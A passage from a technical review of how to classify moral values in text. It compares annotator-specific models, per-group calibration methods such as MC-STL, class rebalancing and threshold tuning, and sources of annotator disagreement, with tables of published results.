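*W* and *b* are shared weights, and *B*ⱼ holds the annotator's bias towards each label. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In an invented example, a tweet's shared scores for purity are 0.2 for virtue, −1.0 for vice and 1.0 for absent, which give probabilities of 28%, 9% and 63%. Adding one annotator's biases of 0.6, 0 and −0.6 to these scores changes the probabilities to 54%, 9% and 37%, so the predicted label changes from absent to virtue.

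With 23 annotators, the bias-only form adds only 69 numbers to the model. A penalty keeps the average annotator's bias close to zero. Each annotator's bias has the same effect on every tweet. In the example, it multiplies the odds of virtue over absent by 3.3. The form can therefore represent an annotator who marks purity often, but not one who marks it only when a tweet mentions religion.

The linear form can represent both. It compresses BERT's output into 256 numbers, *z*, and gives each annotator a full set of weights:

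scores = *W*ⱼ*z* + *b*ⱼ

That is 771 numbers per annotator. One person's weights can respond to religious language and another's to expressions of disgust.

The table shows macro F1 on individual annotations. Ren and colleagues kept all the annotations of a tweet together when they split the data, so no test tweet appeared in training.

| Foundation | Ordinary BERT | Bias-only | Linear | Gain from BERT to linear |
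|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.573 | 0.646 | 0.713 | 0.140 |
| Care | 0.674 | 0.702 | 0.751 | 0.077 |
| Fairness | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.749 | 0.052 |
| Loyalty | 0.621 | 0.643 | 0.700 | 0.079 |
| Purity | 0.563 | 0.627 | 0.729 | 0.166 |
| Average | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.728 | 0.102 |

Nearly all of the gain on purity came from the rare labels. The linear form raised F1 by 0.265 for the virtue label and 0.221 for the vice label, but by only 0.013 for "absent". Ren and colleagues note that authority, loyalty and purity, the three foundations with the lowest agreement, benefited most. But loyalty gained hardly more than care, so the pattern depends mainly on authority and purity.

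The linear form loses its advantage when the aim is to predict one combined label for each tweet. Ren and colleagues get this label by averaging the predictions for all 23 annotators and choosing the most probable label. The bias-only form then does about as well as a BERT model trained on combined labels, while the linear form does substantially worse. They attribute this to noise from predicting how annotators would label tweets on topics those annotators may never have worked on.

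The prediction also averages over all 23 annotators, while the combined label it is meant to predict reflects only the three to eight people who labelled the tweet. Gordon and colleagues' model predicted combined ratings better than an ordinary one, with an average error of 0.27 compared with 0.41, but it was told which ten people had rated each comment. That information doesn't exist for a text that nobody has rated.

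### Is it the annotator or the topic?

Different people labelled different topics in the MFTC, so an annotator's identity also carries information about the tweet. Degradation is much more common in the Hurricane Sandy tweets than in the Baltimore tweets, so two annotators with identical judgement would have very different biases if each had read tweets from only one of the two topics. Ordinary BERT can often recognise the topic from the words, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The teams that worked on each topic may also have developed their own conventions.

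A much simpler method raises further doubts about what the biases represent. Ren and colleagues replaced the learned biases with each annotator's relative label frequency:

P(*c* | *a*) / P(*c*)

The simple ratio is how often annotator *a* uses label *c*, divided by how often annotators overall use it. Someone who marks purity on 18% of their tweets, when the overall rate is 9%, has a ratio of 2. These ratios predicted about as well as the learned biases. Ren and colleagues argue that the biases capture more than label counts because the two sets of numbers differ in size, but if both predict about equally well, that difference doesn't show that the biases contain anything more useful. The comparison also didn't test the linear form, which has the larger gains.

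Some of the differences do seem to be personal. Annotators 5 and 6 belong to a group that labelled many of the same tweets. On care, both tend to choose the vice and avoid the virtue. On fairness, annotator 5 prefers "absent" and seldom marks the virtue, while annotator 6 does the reverse. The topics of their tweets probably can't explain that contrast. Topic also can't help a model predict which of a tweet's annotators marked purity, since they all read the same tweet.

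A developer could measure how much of the gain comes from individual annotators' judgement by shuffling the annotators' names among the labels on each training tweet. If Ana, Ben and Carl labelled a tweet and only Ana marked purity, the developer would assign the three labels to the three names at random, then train the model and test it on the original annotations. Each name would still be linked to the same topics and team, but would no longer carry information about that person's judgement. Any advantage over ordinary BERT that remained would come from the topic or the team, and the part that disappeared would have come from the individual.

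If a personal effect remained, it might still not reflect the annotator's values. One way to test this is to train a model on an annotator's labels for some topics and predict their labels for another. If the annotator has a stable view of purity, their purity labels on hurricanes should help predict those on elections. The annotators' scores on the moral questionnaire would also help, but Ren and colleagues did not have them.

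### Calibration for every group

Modelling groups instead of individuals requires less data from each person. It also raises the question of whether predictions are equally reliable for every group. Suppose half of all readers see purity in a set of texts 80% of the time and the other half see it 20% of the time. A model that always predicts 0.5 matches the overall share of annotations but is off by 30 percentage points for each group.

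Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose a standard called multicalibration that such a model would fail. Take all the members of a group *S* for whom the model predicts the probability *v*, and let *p*(*S*, *v*) be their average true probability. The model is multicalibrated if, for every group in a chosen collection and every prediction *v*,

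|*v* − *p*(*S*, *v*)| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The formal definition makes an exception for a small fraction of each group. The groups can overlap, so a person can count as a woman, a conservative and a conservative woman. To train such a model, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly looks for a group and a predicted value where the average is wrong and corrects those predictions, until it finds no more.

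Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this protection reduces accuracy only slightly. Its main drawback is that the number of examples needed for the algorithm's guarantee grows as the smallest group shrinks. If that group falls from 10% of the population to 1%, the number rises about 32-fold. The model must also be able to determine who is in a group from the information available when it makes the prediction. They give the example of a weather forecast for a city with an 80% chance of rain every day. It is unreasonable to object that the forecast was too pessimistic about the days that turned out sunny, since nobody could have identified those days beforehand.

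Parappan and Henao apply the idea to subjective labels in a model called MC-STL. They first sort the annotations into clusters meant to reflect different values. The clusters can come from the wording of the annotators' reasons, an established list of values such as Schwartz's, or the annotators' demographics. Each cluster *k* has a learned vector, *v*ₖ, which the model adds to the text's vector before predicting the label. The same text can therefore get different predictions for a cluster concerned with care and one concerned with the law.

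The training loss has three parts:

cross-entropy + λ₁ ∑ αₖ KL(*P*ₖ‖*Q*ₖ) + λ₂ ∑ ‖*v*ₖ‖²

Cross-entropy compares each prediction with its annotation. In the middle part, *P*ₖ is the share of the cluster's annotations that are positive, and *Q*ₖ is roughly the share of the model's predictions that exceed *P*ₖ. The weight αₖ is larger for clusters whose labels differ more from the dataset as a whole. The last part keeps the cluster numbers small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two added parts.

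The middle part doesn't require multicalibration. In a cluster where 20% of the labels are positive, a model could predict 0.3 for half of the texts and 0.1 for the rest and be perfectly calibrated. The loss would still penalise it, because 50% of its predictions exceed 0.2. Therefore, only the test results can show whether MC-STL is calibrated for each cluster.

Parappan and Henao compared MC-STL with a pooled model, trained on all annotations without the clusters, and a majority model, trained only on annotations that match the majority. VP-Duty is the part of ValuePrism about duties. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of about 169,000 preferences between pairs of chatbot responses. DICES-990 contains 990 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 60 people. In D3CODE, 4,309 people from eight regions rated social media posts for offensiveness. Each cell gives the results for MC-STL,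 the pooled model and the majority model, in that order.

| Dataset | Source of the clusters | AUC or accuracy | Calibration slope | Minority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP-Duty | Wording of the reasons | 0.76 / 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.99 / 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.51 / 0.37 |
| HH-RLHF | Seven listed values | 0.64 / 0.60 / 0.59 | 1.02 / 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.61 / 0.58 / 0.58 |
| DICES-990 | Demographics | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.66 | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.74 | 0.44 / 0.34 / 0.22 |
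| D3CODE | Demographics | 0.63 / 0.61 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.44 | 0.26 / 0.31 / 0.15 |

AUC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher prediction than a random negative one. For HH-RLHF, the column instead gives accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response got the higher score. The calibration slope compares predictions with the share of annotations that have the label, averaged over the clusters, and the ideal is 1. A slope of 0.56 means that when two predictions differ by 10 percentage points, the shares differ by only 5.6 points, so the predictions are too extreme.

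For preferences, MC-STL gives each response a score that depends on the value cluster. It divides the difference between the two responses' scores by a number learned for that cluster, then converts the result into a probability. Across the seven values, the average calibration slope was near the ideal of 1 for both the pooled model (0.94) and MC-STL (1.02), but the slopes varied much more for the pooled model, with a standard deviation of 0.55 compared with 0.05 for MC-STL. The preference loss omits the middle part described above, so MC-STL's good calibration on this dataset must come from the cluster information and the scaling.

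On D3CODE, MC-STL has a lower minority score than the pooled model. With yes-or-no labels, this score is the average probability a model gives to the labels chosen by outvoted annotators. Parappan and Henao found that the score fell during training as calibration improved. They explain that the dataset describes people only by gender, age and region, so a group such as "Asian" covers contrasting cultures, and fitting the group's average obscures the views of members who disagree with the rest. Gordon and colleagues chose to model individual annotators partly to avoid treating a group as if all its members agreed.

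The score has its own flaw, though, because a model that always predicted 50% would get 0.50, while one that correctly predicted an 80-20 split would get only 0.20. MC-STL's lower score on D3CODE therefore doesn't prove that its predictions are worse.

### Does the cluster give away the label?

On VP-Duty, Parappan and Henao assign each test example to the cluster closest to its rationale, the text that records the reason for the label. A new situation that nobody has judged has no rationale. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' terms, the model relies on a group that can only be identified after someone has judged the situation.

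The cluster can be strong evidence of the label, though with only three clusters it doesn't settle it. One cluster centres on obeying the law and avoiding harm. If most duties of that kind oppose the action, "oppose" is a good guess from the cluster alone. This can't fully explain MC-STL's advantage, because the cluster is the same for every example within it, and MC-STL's average AUC within clusters is still 0.74, compared with 0.69 for the pooled model.

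A bigger problem is that different labels for the same situation in VP-Duty often answer different questions, because GPT-4 labelled each duty separately. In one output from Kaleido, a model Sorensen and colleagues trained on these data, a duty to express displeasure supports honking ten times at a driver who cut you off, while a duty to be a considerate driver opposes it. These labels don't contradict each other, because they concern different duties. The pooled model receives only the situation, so it has to give the same answer for both duties, whereas MC-STL has rough information about which kind of duty is being labelled. Its higher AUC may show only that a model does better when it is given part of the question. A fairer comparison would give the pooled model the full text of the duty, as Kaleido receives.

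Parappan and Henao could predict each cluster's probability from the situation alone, then average MC-STL's predictions, weighted by those probabilities. If the average still beat the pooled model, the advantage would not depend on knowing the rationale. The HH-RLHF result needs a similar check, because the value category could reveal which response was preferred if it was assigned by reading that response.

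The demographic results don't have this problem, because a rater's age and gender are known before they rate anything. The gain on DICES-990, from 0.68 to 0.75, is therefore better evidence for modelling groups than the gain on VP-Duty. On D3CODE, where the descriptions are cruder, the gain is only two points.

### Sparse labels, new people and privacy

The MFTC suits annotator models unusually well because each person made an average of 5,600 annotations, about 520 of which marked purity. Crowdsourced datasets usually have many more annotators and far fewer labels from each. If each annotator labelled 20 tweets and purity were as common as in the MFTC, a typical annotator would mark it about twice, and 14% of annotators would never mark it.

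Grouping annotators who tend to agree, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggested, makes better use of such data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this approach beat both majority voting and modelling each annotator separately on several datasets, and that it needed fewer models than the latter. But it would be hard to apply to the whole MFTC, because some of its annotators labelled few or no tweets in common.

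An annotator layer also has no weights for anyone outside the training data. A developer could ask a new person to label some texts, but 50 texts with a 10% base rate would give only about five examples of the value. Those labels would allow a rough estimate of how often the person marks the value, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, but they are far too few to fit the 771 numbers of the linear form. Demographic information is easier to get, but it produced only about a third of the improvement in Gordon and colleagues' data and barely helped the winning system in the 2025 disagreement competition.

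Small groups, like rare labels, give a model few examples to learn from, and rare labels within small groups give it even fewer. Gordon and colleagues' dataset had thousands of liberal and conservative annotators but only 54 conservative Hispanic men. Their system does not form a jury when there are too few people from the requested group, which is safer than guessing their views.

Better models of individuals also reveal more about them. Gordon and colleagues warn that details such as sexual orientation can be important for choosing a jury, but an attacker might recover them from the data. Removing names gives the MFTC's annotators little protection because they were a small team of students at one university. Publishing the trained annotator layer would reveal a profile of how each student makes moral judgements.

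### Whose judgement to use

A developer who needs one decision must still choose whose predictions to use. With an ordinary classifier, the developer makes this choice without noticing, by accepting whoever labelled the data. In Gordon and colleagues' dataset, those annotators were 74% white. When the researchers asked content moderators to design juries for an online platform, by choosing the mix of annotators whose predictions would count, the 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members. These juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions on average, and changes were more common on comments that divided annotators.

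Adding some members of a minority to a jury doesn't mean that their view will prevail. Suppose religious readers see purity in a tweet with a probability of 0.8 and other readers with a probability of 0.1. If the system averages the probabilities of twelve jurors and applies the purity label when the average is above one half, the tweet gets the label only if at least seven jurors are religious. Jury learning lets the developer decide who forms the majority, but it doesn't protect the people outside that majority.

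Choosing the jury gives the developer considerable power. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and that a platform could blame the jury for decisions the platform is responsible for. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting the people affected challenge it. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn against a less obvious misuse, in which a developer gives more weight to the annotators who best predict the majority label. Dissenters could then have even less influence than under an ordinary majority vote.

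A researcher measuring moral language can avoid choosing between groups by reporting each group's predictions separately, but a filter has to either keep or remove a post. Neither can represent people who never labelled anything. On the whole, the MFTC's annotators cared little about purity, so no weighting of their judgements can reliably show how devout readers would see a tweet, and someone would have to recruit devout annotators to find out.

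## Rebalancing the data or keeping its natural frequencies

Purity will still be rare in the data, whoever labels it. Suppose a model trained on the MFTC gives a tweet a 0.30 probability of expressing purity. That is more than three times purity's base rate of 9.33%, so something in the tweet has raised the model's estimate, but a developer who counts a label as present only when its probability is above one half will record purity as absent. Developers disagree about what went wrong.

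One view is that the training data contains too few examples of purity for the model to learn to recognise it. Developers usually train a network on small batches of texts and adjust its weights after each batch. With 16 texts per batch and a label that applies to 2% of texts, 72% of the batches contain no example of the label, and from these the model learns only to predict "absent" for that label. On this view, the developer should rebalance the data so that rare values have more influence on training.

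The other view is that 0.30 may be exactly right. If three in ten such tweets express purity, the mistake is the decision threshold of one half, the probability above which the model marks a label. The developer should then train on the data's natural frequencies and lower the threshold.

### Ways of rebalancing

Oversampling repeats texts that have the rare label, and undersampling drops texts that lack it. A developer could balance the purity annotations in the MFTC by using each of the 11,982 positive ones nearly ten times, or by keeping only 11,982 of the 116,436 negative ones. Undersampling makes training faster, but here it would throw away 81% of the corpus.

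A developer can also create synthetic examples. The best-known method, SMOTE, picks a positive example and one of its nearest positive neighbours, then places a new example at a random point between them. This suits columns of numbers better than text, because tweets can't be averaged directly, although a developer can interpolate between the lists of numbers that BERT produces. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) warns that even with medical records, SMOTE can produce combinations of measurements that no patient could have. For text, a developer can instead paraphrase the rare examples.

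Class weighting leaves the data alone and multiplies the loss on positive examples by a constant *w*:

−[*w* *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

A weight of 10 has the same effect on the total loss as using every positive example ten times.

Focal loss, which computer vision researchers developed for finding objects in images, gives more weight to examples that the model finds hard. If *p*꜀ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, the loss is

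−(1 − *p*꜀)^γ ln *p*꜀

When γ is 2, the factor in front of the logarithm is 0.81 if *p*꜀ is 0.1 and 0.01 if it is 0.9. Focal loss therefore reduces the influence of easy examples, which for a rare label are mostly negatives.

Focal loss alone, however, shouldn't make a model mark purity more often at a threshold of one half. It pulls predictions towards one half from both sides, but not past it. For a text with a true 30% chance of expressing purity, the prediction that minimises the loss is 0.42, and for a text with a 9.3% chance it is 0.30. To make the model mark purity more often, the developer must also add a class weight or lower the threshold.

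### Texts with several labels

Resampling works on whole texts, so repeating a tweet that expresses purity also repeats its other labels. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 tweets express purity, 200 express care and 45 express both. To make purity as common as its absence, the developer has to use each purity tweet about ten times, which raises the share of care from 20% to 34%. Rebalancing care afterwards would change the share of purity again. Undersampling also raises the share of care. Keeping only 90 of the 910 tweets without purity leaves about 60 of the 200 care tweets, so the model has far fewer examples of care to learn from.

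With twenty values, repeating or dropping texts usually cannot balance them all. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) mentions algorithms by Francisco Charte and colleagues that reduce the imbalance in such data.

Class weighting mostly avoids the problem because each label has its own term in the loss. Weighting the purity term doesn't change the loss for care, although both labels still share a network. Another solution is to train a separate model for each label.

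### What balancing does to the probabilities

Take a group of texts that the model can't tell apart, and let *q* be the share that express purity. With class weighting, their average loss is

−[*wq* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Setting the slope with respect to *p* to zero gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *w* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

Weighting the positives by *w* multiplies the predicted odds of a positive label by *w*. Repeating each positive *w* times, or keeping only one in every *w* negatives, has the same effect.

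Balancing purity in the MFTC takes a weight of 116,436/11,982, or about 9.7. For the tweet with a true probability of 0.30, the odds of 0.43 become 4.2, and the predicted probability becomes 0.81. The developer can undo the change after training with

*q* = *p* / (*p* + *w*(1 − *p*))

which turns 0.81 back into 0.30.

The distortion matters most to a developer who wants the probabilities to reflect how much annotators disagree. If one annotator in three sees purity in a tweet, the soft label is 0.33. A model trained on individual annotations, with positive labels weighted by 9.7, would learn to predict 0.83, making a minority reading look like the view of a large majority.

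By the same formula, a weighted model's prediction exceeds one half when *q* exceeds 1/(1 + *w*). With full balancing, that value is the base rate, 9.33%. If the model has enough data and flexibility to learn the true probabilities under either kind of training, balanced training with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as natural training with a threshold of 0.0933. Rebalancing can improve on a lower threshold only when this condition fails, for instance because the model is too simple or the rare examples are too few.

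The frequencies in most value corpora are only loosely "natural". The MFTC's creators, for example, searched for moral tweets. If purity is rarer where the developer uses the model, even an unweighted model will predict it too often. The developer can correct for this by multiplying the predicted odds of purity by the ratio of its odds in the new material to its odds in the training data. Lin and colleagues found purity in 3.8% of randomly drawn hurricane tweets. At that base rate, a prediction of 0.30 from a model trained on the MFTC would become 0.14. This correction assumes that tweets expressing purity look the same in the new material as in the training data.

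### Choosing the threshold

The threshold should depend on what mistakes cost. If the probability that a text expresses purity is *q*, marking it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) times the cost of a false positive. Leaving it unmarked has an expected cost of *q* times the cost of a miss. Marking is cheaper when

*q* > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

A moderator who considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm should therefore use a threshold of 1/6, or about 0.17. Full balancing also gives misses a weight relative to false alarms, though few developers choose that weight deliberately. For purity, a miss counts 9.7 times as much as a false alarm, only because purity is rare in the corpus.

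Researchers who have no costs in mind usually try to maximise F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that if the probabilities are well calibrated, the best threshold is half the best F1 the model can attain. The reason is easiest to see when we write F1 in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × correct marks / (texts marked + texts that have the label)

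Marking one more text adds 1 to F1's denominator and, on average, 2*q* to its numerator, where *q* is the probability that the text has the label. That raises F1 only if 2*q* is larger than the current F1, so the model should mark texts until *q* falls to half of F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds one half.

If the best attainable F1 for purity is 0.4, the threshold should be 0.2. With full balancing, the model marks every text with a probability above 0.093, and the additional texts lower F1. In the ideal case, the weight on positive texts that maximises F1 at a threshold of one half is 2/F1 − 1, where F1 is the best attainable score. For an F1 of 0.4 the weight is 4, well below the 9.7 that balances the data. The ideal weight falls as the attainable F1 rises, so balancing overshoots further for better models. Full balancing would be right for purity only if the best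 attainable F1 were 0.187, barely above the 0.171 that a model gets by marking every text.

Lipton and colleagues show that if a model has learned nothing about a label and gives every text the same probability, it gets the highest expected F1 by marking all of them. A developer who tunes each threshold for macro F1 may therefore end up marking a rare value in every text, and won't see this in the average. The best threshold also depends on the other texts in the dataset, which is hard to justify to someone whose post a filter has removed. In one of their examples, a text with a probability of 0.1 gets the label if every other text has a lower probability, but not if it belongs to a large set of texts with probabilities of 0.5.

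### What value classifiers have gained

*MoralBERT* (Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate BERT model for each moral foundation's virtue and vice on a combined dataset of 36,132 posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook. It weighted each class by *N*/*N*꜀, the total number of training examples divided by the number in that class, which fully balances the classes. Only 715 of the posts have the purity label, so if all the others count as negatives, a purity post has about 50 times the weight of a negative one.

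The models' average F1 on the positive class was 0.45, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4, which had no training examples from these datasets. Their F1 for purity was 0.49. Preniqi and colleagues say class weighting played a significant role, but they report no results without it, so the gain could come entirely from training on labelled posts. Degradation had more examples than purity (1,045) but a much lower F1 (0.23), so rarity can't fully explain the low scores.

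In the ideal case, a weight of 50 would make the model mark purity whenever its true chance exceeded 2%. If an F1 of at least 0.49 is attainable, the threshold that maximizes F1 is much higher, at about 25% or more. The real model may not have marked purity that readily, because BERT is large enough to fit a small set of positive examples almost perfectly, and once the loss on an example is close to zero, multiplying it by 50 changes little. Only a comparison with an unweighted model would show how much the weights mattered.

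The ValueEval competitions of 2023 and 2024 compared systems for detecting Schwartz's values. In 2023, 39 teams worked on the Touché23-ValueEval arguments. *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Schroter, Dementieva and Groh, 2023) describes the winning system. *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché* (Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2024) summarises other leading entries.

| Team in 2023 | Treatment of rare values | Score |
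|---|---|---|
| Adam Smith | One threshold of 0.26 for all values | 0.56 |
| John Arthur | One threshold of 0.2 for all values | 0.55 |
| PAI | A loss that gives rare values more weight | 0.54 |
| Andronicus of Rhodes | Two ways of dividing up the data | 0.48 |

A baseline that assigned every value to every argument scored 0.26, and an ordinary BERT scored 0.42. The competition computed its score from precision and recall, each averaged over all values, so the score is at least as high as macro F1.

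The two best teams lowered the threshold, but the table doesn't prove that this works better than weighting. The top three scores are within 0.02 of each other, and the teams used different models; the Adam Smith team, for instance, averaged the predictions of twelve networks. Schroter and colleagues tried weighting the loss by class frequency and found slightly lower performance, but they caution that such early comparisons depend on chance and on the other training settings.

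Their threshold was close to the 0.28 that Lipton and colleagues' rule gives, which is half the F1 of 0.56. Two smaller versions of the system, which scored 0.57 and 0.55, had thresholds of 0.27 and 0.25. The agreement is partly luck, because the rule applies to one label at a time and assumes calibrated probabilities. A single threshold for twenty values will also be far from the optimum for some of them. The final system's F1 ranged from 0.25 for hedonism to 0.82 for "Universalism: nature", so the rule would give thresholds from about 0.13 to 0.41.

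The 2024 competition covered 19 values in 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, and its labels were more imbalanced. "Security: societal" had over 5,000 labels in the training and validation data, while humility had 151 among 59,662 sentences. Full balancing would need weights of about 11 and 394 respectively. Legkas and colleagues won the main task with a system that combined class weights, several loss functions and a lowered threshold. The system also used larger models, separate components for the nine languages and the two preceding sentences as context, so its success can't be credited to the weights. In *Edward Said at Touché*, Aydin, Shaar and Cardie (2024) tested several sampling strategies but attributed their lead of at least two F1 points over the baselines to training on English translations.

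Yeste and Rosso isolated the effect of the threshold on the same data. They trained DeBERTa without class weights and repeated each run with three random seeds. With a threshold of 0.5, its macro F1 over the 19 values was 0.282. Choosing a single threshold, typically about 0.30, on separate validation data raised it to 0.315 without retraining. RoBERTa improved from 0.267 to 0.309. Adding word lists, topics or the preceding sentences to the tuned model raised macro F1 by at most 0.005, which was within the variation between seeds.

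Yeste and Rosso also ran an experiment close to a test of undersampling. They trained one model only on the 51.5% of sentences that express at least one value, which roughly doubled every value's base rate, and used a second model to screen out sentences without values at test time. With tuned thresholds and the same input features, this two-model system had a macro F1 of 0.302, compared with 0.316 for a model trained on every sentence. Its tuned threshold was 0.40 instead of 0.25, the change we would expect if the predicted odds had doubled. The screening model's mistakes may explain the lower score, so the result doesn't show that undersampling was harmful.

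Tuning can go wrong when there are few positive examples. Adam Smith's developers chose their threshold on 300 arguments, which would include only nine cases of a value with a base rate of 3%. This is a good reason to share one threshold among the values. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) reports that tuning separate thresholds for broad groups of values raised macro F1 from 0.41 to 0.57 for the pair "social focus" and "personal focus". For the much less balanced pair "openness" and "conservation", tuning lowered it from 0.417 to 0.38, because the thresholds fitted peculiarities of the validation data. The paper recommends keeping the thresholds for very rare labels close to a shared value.

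### Controlled tests on medical data

The best evidence on rebalancing comes from models that predict medical risks. Andersen and colleagues summarise two sets of simulations. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) found that oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE made logistic regression greatly overestimate the risk of the rare outcome without ranking patients any better. Changing the classification threshold of a model trained without rebalancing produced the same balance between missed cases and false alarms. Carriero and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results with a range of machine learning methods.

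Andersen and colleagues then tested the three techniques on ten real datasets in which the outcome occurred in 1.9% to 34.9% of cases. They balanced only the training data, left the test data at its original frequencies, and kept everything else about each model the same. Ranking hardly changed, with a typical change in AUC of −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, got worse by 0.03 to 0.08.

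Their results also let us check the odds formula. Multiplying the odds by *w* adds ln *w* to the log-odds, so we can calculate how much balancing should raise the predictions for each dataset. The last three columns show how much it actually raised them. We calculated these values from the published calibration intercepts, which measure systematic over- or underestimation on the log-odds scale.

| Prediction | Base rate | Expected rise | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
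|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes (boosted trees) | 4.0% | 3.18 | 3.22 | 3.07 | 1.61 |
| Coronary artery disease (logistic regression) | 11.1% | 2.08 | 2.17 | 2.13 | 2.10 |
| Self-reported diabetes (neural network) | 13.9% | 1.82 | 1.74 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| Death in intensive care (boosted trees) | 4.6% | 3.03 | 3.11 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

Undersampling raised the predictions by almost exactly the expected amount in all four cases. Oversampling and SMOTE sometimes had a much smaller effect, most clearly in the intensive care data. This is probably because a flexible model learns the repeated patients individually, so its predictions rise for those patients and much less for new ones. The correction formula would then overcorrect, which fits what Carriero and colleagues found, that standard recalibration could not fully repair the damage. A developer who has rebalanced the data should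 therefore check the corrected probabilities on untouched data.

Rebalancing can't improve the best attainable F1 if it leaves the ranking of texts unchanged. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks texts by their true probabilities can reach the best possible F1 with the right threshold. Rebalancing that only multiplies all the odds by the same number keeps that ranking.

Rebalancing can help when a model is too simple to rank examples correctly. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) gives an artificial example with 100,000 highly imbalanced data points and a best possible F1 of 67.5%. Without threshold tuning, the best classifier, a support vector machine that weighted errors on one class more heavily, reached 58.0%. Tuning its threshold raised its F1 to 67.5%, but logistic regression never got above 56.5%. Weighting can therefore change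 what a limited model learns, and threshold tuning can then correct its decisions.

The effect on probabilities should carry over from medicine to values, since it follows from the loss, not the subject. The finding that rebalancing doesn't improve ranking is less certain to carry over. Most of the medical models use a modest number of measurements to predict a single outcome, whereas a value classifier adapts a large language model to many labels at once, some with only a few hundred examples. There was one exception even in Andersen and colleagues' data. When a random forest predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

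Class weighting raised accuracy on all five datasets in Alshehri and colleagues' comparison of article-comment pairs. This result also suggests that weighting can improve learning. If a model's probabilities were already correct, weighting could only lower its accuracy, because picking the most likely class would already be the most accurate choice.

A fair test of weighting in value classifiers would compare weighted and unweighted versions of the same model, with each version's threshold tuned on the same validation data. Comparing both at a threshold of 0.5 favours weighting, because weighting acts like lowering the threshold.

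### Repeated examples and repeated errors

Rebalancing also magnifies mistakes in the labels. In the earlier example with a 10% base rate, 25 of the 115 positive majority labels and 3.6% of all 1,000 labels were wrong. To balance this dataset, a developer would use each positive tweet 7.7 times. The 25 false positives would become about 194 training examples, and the share of wrong labels would rise to 12%.

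The other techniques have the same problem. Class weighting multiplies the loss on the 25 false positives by 7.7. Undersampling keeps all 25 and discards most of the correct negatives. SMOTE may create new examples halfway between a mislabelled tweet and a correctly labelled one. Focal loss gives extra weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability, many of which are wrong.

Training on natural frequencies doesn't remove these errors, and in the ideal case they would distort the probabilities just as much. But in practice, a network trained on the same wrong label eight times in each pass through the data is more likely to memorise it. The risk is greatest for the rarest values. With a weight of 394, one sentence wrongly labelled as humility would count as much as 394 sentences without that label.

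New examples show the model new ways of expressing a value, which copies of existing examples don't. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found that BERT performed better on their 9,324 arguments than on an earlier collection of 5,270, even though the distribution of labels made the task harder.

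## How much of the disagreement is error

Whether developers should correct labels or keep the full spread depends on whether most disagreement comes from mistakes or from defensible differences. Researchers can test this, although much of the most direct evidence comes from work on hate speech and language inference rather than moral values.

### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose three annotators read a tweet complaining that a developer is building a car park over an old cemetery, and only one of them marks purity. One of the others may have made a mistake, reading too quickly and missing the word "cemetery". The guidelines may not specify whether disturbing graves counts as a purity concern or as disrespect for tradition, which belongs to authority. The tweet may not make clear whether the writer is upset about the graves or the traffic. The annotators may also have different values,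 and someone who sees nothing sacred in a grave may not notice that the writer does.

Each source should leave different traces.

| Source | The same person labels the text again | The annotator reviews their own explanation later | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The label usually changes | They reject it | Other people reject the explanation too |
| Unclear guidelines | The label usually stays the same | They defend it | A clearer definition reduces the disagreement |
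| Ambiguous text | The label may change | They may accept several readings | More context reduces the disagreement |
| Different values | The label usually stays the same | They defend it | The same people differ in the same way on many texts |

Repeat labelling can measure how much of the disagreement is lasting. Suppose Ana would mark a tweet with probability *p* each time she labelled it afresh, and Ben with probability *q*. Ana's first and second labels would differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and Ben's with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The probability that Ana's label differs from Ben's is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which equals

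*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first two terms add up to the average rate at which Ana and Ben disagree with themselves, and the last term comes from the lasting difference between them. If pairs of annotators differ on 20% of tweets, and annotators change their own labels on 8%, then 40% of the disagreement is unstable and 60% is lasting.

Annotators may change their labels because a text supports two readings, so unstable labels are not always mistakes. Lasting differences between annotators, including those that annotator models learn, do not necessarily reflect different values. Annotators who remember their earlier answers will seem more consistent than they are, so they should relabel the texts weeks later.

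### What the guidelines ask for

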